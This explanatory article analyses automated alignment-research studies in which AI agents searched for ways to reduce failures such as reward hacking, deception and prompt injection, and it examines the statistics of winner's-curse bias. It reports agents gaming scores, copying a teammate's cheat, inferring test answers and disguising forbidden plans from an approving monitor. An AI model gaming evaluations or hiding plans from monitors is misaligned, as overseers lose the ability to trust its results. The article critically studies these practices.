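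Researchers could test this explanation by first checking whether better questions produce stronger and more accurate preferences, then rerunning the method with nothing else changed. If the preferences improve but the gain still does not appear, elicitation was not the main problem. For now, the trial's result could also mean that the method works only on small models, or that the gain is real but too small for the trial to detect.

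Ideas that the search rejected may also deserve a second test. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed with these small models, but Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work with more capable ones.

### Why nine agents are not nine replications

Agreement among nine agents that share a forum is much weaker evidence that a method works than agreement among nine unconnected laboratories would be. The agents all used the same underlying model and test cases, and they could build on each other's programs. If one agent posted a method with a lucky score, another could copy it, get a similar score on the same cases and seem to confirm it.

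The agents' ideas also tended to converge. In a comparison run without assigned starting directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, though they still scored almost triple the human baseline. Assigned directions kept the ideas more varied and led to a higher final score, but every idea was still evaluated on the same test cases.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the errors of *n* equally noisy results have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as that of

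*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With nine agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 results. Adding more agents would never raise it above two.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, apply this concern to automated alignment research in general. They describe an AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is safe. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how such models work, they can fail together. Counting them as independent will make a safety assessment overconfident, even if each paper states its uncertainty correctly. The agents' shared weights and training data add correlations that may be hard to identify.

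Bad practice can also spread through shared work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated on programming tasks after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. However, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat.

A replication would be more independent if agents based on a different model worked from a written description of the method, without access to the forum or the original programs. They would train with new seeds and submit one final set of predictions on new data. Several groups working this way could still make mistakes common to all language models, but one group's lucky score could no longer influence the others.

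## Automated research on ten alignment failures

The weak-to-strong agents could check their ideas against the final test as often as they liked. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that project, reported a study that withheld more tests from the search. Its agents looked for ways to train language models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, called alignment failures. One is sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Another is deception, in which a model under pressure makes a false statement about something it gets right in a neutral context.

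For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They started from a literature survey written by other agents. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score, and posted the result and code for the whole team. Agents could not write the training answers themselves or take them from a stronger model, so a gain could not come from copying a better-behaved model.

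### Separating the search from the tests

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, a separate program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the trained model had closed:

gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the third gap, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not get a good score by improving the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

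Before training, the agent had to describe its method without any results, and the system froze the text. A monitoring model compared the description with the code and rejected methods whose descriptions were inaccurate or left out important details. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing the score. It is weaker than registering a single hypothesis, because a team can register 150 methods and report the best.

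The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test examples. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and got back only summary scores. Some of the weak-to-strong agents had worked out individual test answers from changes in the score, and this setup made that much harder.

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which was not used in the search and tested the same behaviour in a different setting. The agents did not know which benchmark it was, and the operating system blocked access to its data. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing, the held-out benchmark used a model that operates software tools.

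The final test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model writes scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Because these scenarios are designed to cause failures, the scores do not measure how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues took the top three methods on each leaderboard and chose the one with the best held-out score to audit and to try on larger models. They acknowledge that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice. If the three methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average. Their main claim about the held-out benchmark avoids this problem because they reported the leaderboard's first-placed method, whatever its held-out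 score. They did not use the Petri results to select anything in these ten searches, so those results are free of the winner's curse.

### Gains outside the search

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect there, each would have an even chance of coming out ahead, and the probability of ten out of ten would be about 0.1%. This is strong evidence that the searches found real improvements, although it does not measure their size. The selected methods also improved held-out scores on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length, and the same was true of the larger models.

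The first version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gives the scores on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. It also gives the best score among ideas from human researchers, who worked on seven of the failures.

| Failure | Methods proposed by agents | Gap closed, agents' best | Gap closed, best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
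| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 162 | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 169 | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | 125 | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | 216 | 26% | 12% |

Reward hacking here means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful.

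A higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on models trained with methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, the untrained model had a misbehaviour rating of 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. On deception, the corresponding ratings were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7, so the winner did no better than the middling method. Luck could explain this pattern, because a method that won by luck would not keep its advantage in an audit. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a limit to how safe these small models can become. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

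In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The search used Petri as its score, so the 65% is the best of many results on the evaluation set and is probably somewhat too high.

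### Optimizing a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks from the main search, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

The same method closed 69% of the gap on the official held-out benchmark, so it would have looked like a general fix on that benchmark alone. A held-out test can share a feature with the search benchmark that other tests lack, so success on it does not show that a method works broadly. The Petri audits are therefore an important part of the evidence for the ten main results.

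The researchers repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but on the benchmarks the teams had not seen, the average change for each team's winner was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. New questions from the original benchmark would not have exposed this failure to generalize, because the improvement on that type of question was real.

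A model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything, so the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods had closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted ones.

### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The study's team implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

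The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and a team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the human researchers had to submit a finished plan without running any experiments, while the agents could see which benchmark was lowering their score and try again. Scoring by geometric mean makes this difference more important, because a plan that works on two benchmarks and fails on the third gets zero. A plan also gets zero if it fails the check on the model's general abilities. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but failed that check. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

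Anthropic's summary of the study reports a larger gap for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers. The 85% averages the winners of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas, two of which scored 68% and 51% and the other four apparently zero. Comparing the best agent result with the best human one gives 82% and 68%.

Those two best methods also share their central idea, which is to find facts that the model states correctly when asked neutrally, then train it to give the same answers under pressure. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. Much of the agents' lead on deception may therefore have come from refining a method that a person could also propose.

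Starting from human ideas did not help the agents. Thirty runs that each began with one of the human ideas scored about the same as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. All of these runs began with the same kind of literature survey, which may already have contained much of what the researchers knew.

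### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues say that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. To see how large the bias could be, suppose the untrained model gets 50% on each of three benchmarks with 200 questions each, and all 150 methods truly raise this to 75%, closing half the gap to 100%. The standard error on one benchmark is then 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, or 6.1% of the 50-point gap. Averaging the three benchmarks reduces it to about 3.5% of the gap. The highest of 150 independent scores is on average 2.65 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would appear to close about 59% of the gap instead of 50%.

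The errors are not independent, however, because every method faces the same questions. If the test happens to contain unusually easy questions, all 150 scores are too high but the ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between methods can help one of them win. If every pair of methods has errors with correlation ρ, the winner's expected overstatement is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

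Other studies suggest that this correlation can be substantial. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that similarity between image classifiers lets researchers reuse a test set for longer without overfitting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared language models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. After reducing the influence of extreme answers, it found a correlation of about 0.65 between different models' errors on the same questions. A correlation of 0.65 would reduce the overstatement in the example from 9 points to 5.5.

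The correlation may have been higher in the alignment study because all methods for a given failure started from the same model and many used the same technique. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. With a correlation of 0.9, the overstatement would be about 3 points. It would also be smaller because the methods were not equally good, which left far fewer than 150 with a real chance of winning. But randomness in training and judging differs from method to method and adds to the error.

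An overstatement of 9 points would barely affect the agents' 64-point lead on prompt injection or their 57-point lead on jailbreaks, but it could account for most of their 14-point lead on deception. To measure the bias, the researchers could retrain each winning method with new seeds and test it on new questions.

### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods

After each run, a monitoring model read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and rated each part for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every transcript that the monitor had flagged. It confirmed cheating attempts for 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some fell into more than one category:

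- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In ten, it created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved methods.

Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that was already good, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The 39 attempts are only those the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

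Removing these attempts does little about the winner's curse, because the researchers still report the best of the remaining methods for each failure.

### What the capability check could miss

Safety training can damage a model's other abilities, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions to follow. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

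This rule is lenient. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, each interval extends about 6 points on either side of the score, so two intervals overlap unless the scores differ by more than about 12 points. Chen and colleagues put the smallest detectable drop at 11 to 13 points. A method that lowers the model's score by 10 points would therefore usually pass.

Drops of this size did occur. For all ten failures, the reported method lowered accuracy at following instructions, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Any one drop could be chance, but ten drops out of ten are as unlikely as ten gains out of ten on the held-out benchmarks. The method for reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points. The first version of the paper described the agents as "preserving general capability", which the later version changed to "largely preserving".

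A better test would compare the two models question by question, since both answer the same ones. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of 200 questions, a drop of about 5.4 points would be statistically significant. Using more questions would also help by making smaller drops detectable.

A loose limit matters more in a search than in a single experiment, because the highest-scoring methods are often the ones that lose the most on other measures. Two week-long searches on larger models show this. Twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, with Petri scoring the results and a limit on how often the model could refuse harmless requests. On the smaller of the two models, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap but broke that limit. The best accepted method closed 22% and was right at the limit. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 made the model refuse too many harmless requests.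 Without the limit, the researchers would have reported a model that looked much safer but was less useful.

### Failures that the benchmarks do not measure

The agents could work only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. A new kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve, and a method that made the misbehaviour worse would lose no points. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems is likely to have, so researchers can build tests in advance.

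Rare failures pose a similar problem. The study used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, so there was plenty of misbehaviour to reduce. If a model misbehaved only once in 1,000 conversations, a method that made this ten times rarer and a method that did nothing would usually both get a perfect score on a 200-conversation test.

The study also did not test whether the improvements last. Developers may train a model further after its safety training, for example with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and this could undo some of the improvement. Researchers could test this by giving the treated and untreated models the same further training, then repeating the audits.

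Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, even for common, well-known failures. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem is especially serious for advanced AI, because nobody can safely put a possibly misaligned system in a position to cause great harm and see what it does. Researchers must instead judge how well the proxies predict behaviour in such situations, and Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in this judgement.

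Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate because they judge methods by benchmarks chosen in advance. This is a good answer to the worry that agents will persuade people with bad arguments, but it leaves open whether the benchmarks measure what matters, which people had to decide before the search began. Anthropic's earlier report on the weak-to-strong agents identified the main bottleneck as finding measures that agents can optimize without overfitting.
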